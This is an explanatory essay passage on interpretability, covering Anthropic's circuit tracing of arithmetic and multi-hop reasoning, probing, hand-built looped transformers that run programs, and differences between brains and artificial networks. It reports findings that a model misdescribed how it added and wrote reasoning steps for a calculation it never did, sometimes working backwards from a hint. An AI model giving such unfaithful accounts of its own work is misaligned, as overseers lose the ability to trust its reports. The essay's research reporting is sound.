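Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a model, when asked how it had added two numbers, described carrying the 1. The paper suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, while training directly shaped how it adds. Neither the model's account nor the comparison with a program was a good guide to how it added.

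The team also found that the features for "6 plus 9" were active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, they helped the model predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced them with features for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the features help compute the year's last digit, because the hypothesis predicted which digit would change and to what. The features resemble a subroutine, a piece of code that many parts of a program can use, though no instruction calls them.

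Other language models may not add in the same way. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of units for the ones, tens and hundreds digits. Changing one group altered the model's prediction for that digit. Anthropic also found a separate circuit for the ones digit, but alongside a rough estimate of the whole sum rather than a separate calculation for each digit.

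Some results fit the comparison with a program better. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered Austin, and the team found features for Texas active at an intermediate step. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento, much as a program would if someone overwrote a variable halfway through. But the model used a more direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas. The team found several paths working at once in almost every prompt they studied.

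Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes captured a small part of what the model did. Some of their tests are also weaker than they look, because the way they change a feature guarantees that certain effects inside the model will match the hypothesis. They therefore put most weight on changes in the final output.

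### Hypotheses and interventions

These cases support the working rule that a comparison with a program or a brain can suggest what a part does, but the evidence has to come from changing that part and checking a prediction about the result. Jonas and Kording changed the chip without a hypothesis about what each transistor was for, so they learned only which ones a game needed. Lyu and colleagues did better with the fly because their model predicted how each change would move the activity bump.

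The rule also applies to probing, a common method in which researchers train a small program to extract some piece of information from a network's activations. As *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) explains, a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. The study of the chip had the same problem, since the activity of some transistors tracked the brightness of pixels they didn't control.

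The same paper proposes clinical records as an outside standard for claims about language models. Doctors have recorded for more than a century which language abilities people lose after damage to particular parts of the brain, and the paper reports that these records match its findings about models. The match can suggest where to look, but it doesn't show that a model and a brain produce language in the same way, because quite different systems can fail in similar ways.

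### A network built to run instructions

Researchers have designed some artificial networks to have an instruction cycle. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) chose the weights of a transformer by hand. Transformers are the type of network used in current language models, and their attention layers copy information from one position in the input to another. This network's input contains a scratchpad, a memory and a list of commands. The network runs in a loop, with each output becoming the next input. Its only instruction is subtract-and-jump, as in the one-instruction machines described earlier.

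Every position has an address made of 1s and −1s, and part of the scratchpad serves as the program counter. To fetch the next command, an attention layer compares the counter with every address by multiplying them digit by digit and adding up the products. In three digits, address 5 is written (1, −1, 1). It scores 3 against itself, 1 against address 4, which is (1, −1, −1), and −3 against address 2, which is (−1, 1, −1). The layer amplifies these differences until only the exact match counts, then copies that position's contents to the scratchpad.

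The network handles a jump by working out both possible next addresses and cancelling one. For each digit it computes

next digit = 2 × max(0, *n* − *f*) + 2 × max(0, *j* − (1 − *f*)) − 1

where *n* is the digit of the following address, *j* is the digit of the address to jump to, and *f* is 1 if the network should jump and 0 if not. When *f* is 0, the second term is always 0 and the formula gives *n*. When *f* is 1, it gives *j*.

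Nine layers are enough for a program of any length, because the loop reuses them for every instruction. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) describes a similar machine built without attention from a plain 23-layer network.

In Olah's mapping the weights are the program, but in these machines the weights act as the processor and the input contains the program, so which comparison fits depends on the network. Giannou and colleagues warn that their method is unrelated to how people train real language models, and they advise against relying too heavily on the comparison with a CPU. Their work, like the universality proofs, shows what a network can do with the right weights, but Claude 3.5 Haiku learned a different way to add in training.

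A language model that writes out its reasoning comes closer to an instruction cycle, since each word it writes becomes part of its next input. In this it resembles the volunteer who works through instructions on cards. But the written steps can misrepresent the computation inside the model. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to produce its steps.

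### What brains can still offer AI

The units of most artificial networks still compute a weighted sum and apply a simple function to it. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues call this a dramatic oversimplification of a neuron, partly because of what dendrites can do (*A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, 2025). The table combines some of the differences they list with others from earlier sections.

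| | Typical artificial network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a unit | A number, computed when the program reaches it | Spikes, at any moment |
| State that a unit keeps | None of its own | Voltage, calcium, proteins and more |
| Learning | An algorithm adjusts all the weights, which then stay fixed | Synapses change during use |
| Memory | Usually separate from the processor | In the same tissue that does the processing |
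| After damage | Little recovery | Partial recovery through rewiring |

Brains have given AI some of its central ideas, including the weighted sum and the layers of feature detectors in image-recognition networks, but backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) reports preliminary work by Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University, which found that networks learned better when their units fired at different rates. The group also proposes that signals modelled on neuromodulators would help networks keep learning new things. Ramaswamy warns that too much biological detail uses too much computing power, so the problem is to find which details are worth including.

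Energy efficiency is a common reason for copying the brain, but the brain's 20 watts is a misleading figure unless one also counts the work done. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares energy per token. People speak 100 to 300 words a minute, roughly 3 to 10 tokens a second, so a 20-watt brain uses about 2 to 6 joules per token. Language models on an older graphics processor use a similar amount or less, but the comparison includes any model that scores at least as well as GPT-2, a weak system from 2019.

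Olin-Ammentorp sees more promise in learning and in dealing with the physical world. A driver who hears a strange rumble from one wheel can pick it out from the traffic, the weather and the car's usual noises, and form a question about it. A language model typically receives the question after someone has done that work. Adapting a leading model to a new purpose also takes perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the operations used to train it, or at least 10²² operations, while a person can respond differently after a single experience.

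Engineers can use a biological feature that improves their network even if it works differently in the brain. The standard is higher for neuroscientists who use artificial networks as models of the brain. Quanta Magazine reports that Ev Fedorenko's group at MIT has found similarities between the activity of language models and that of the human brain. But the averaged activity of the Atari's processor also looked like a brain's. Researchers can test the resemblance by using a language model to predict which new sentences will excite a person's language areas strongly and which will excite them little, then recording the person's brain activity as they read those sentences.
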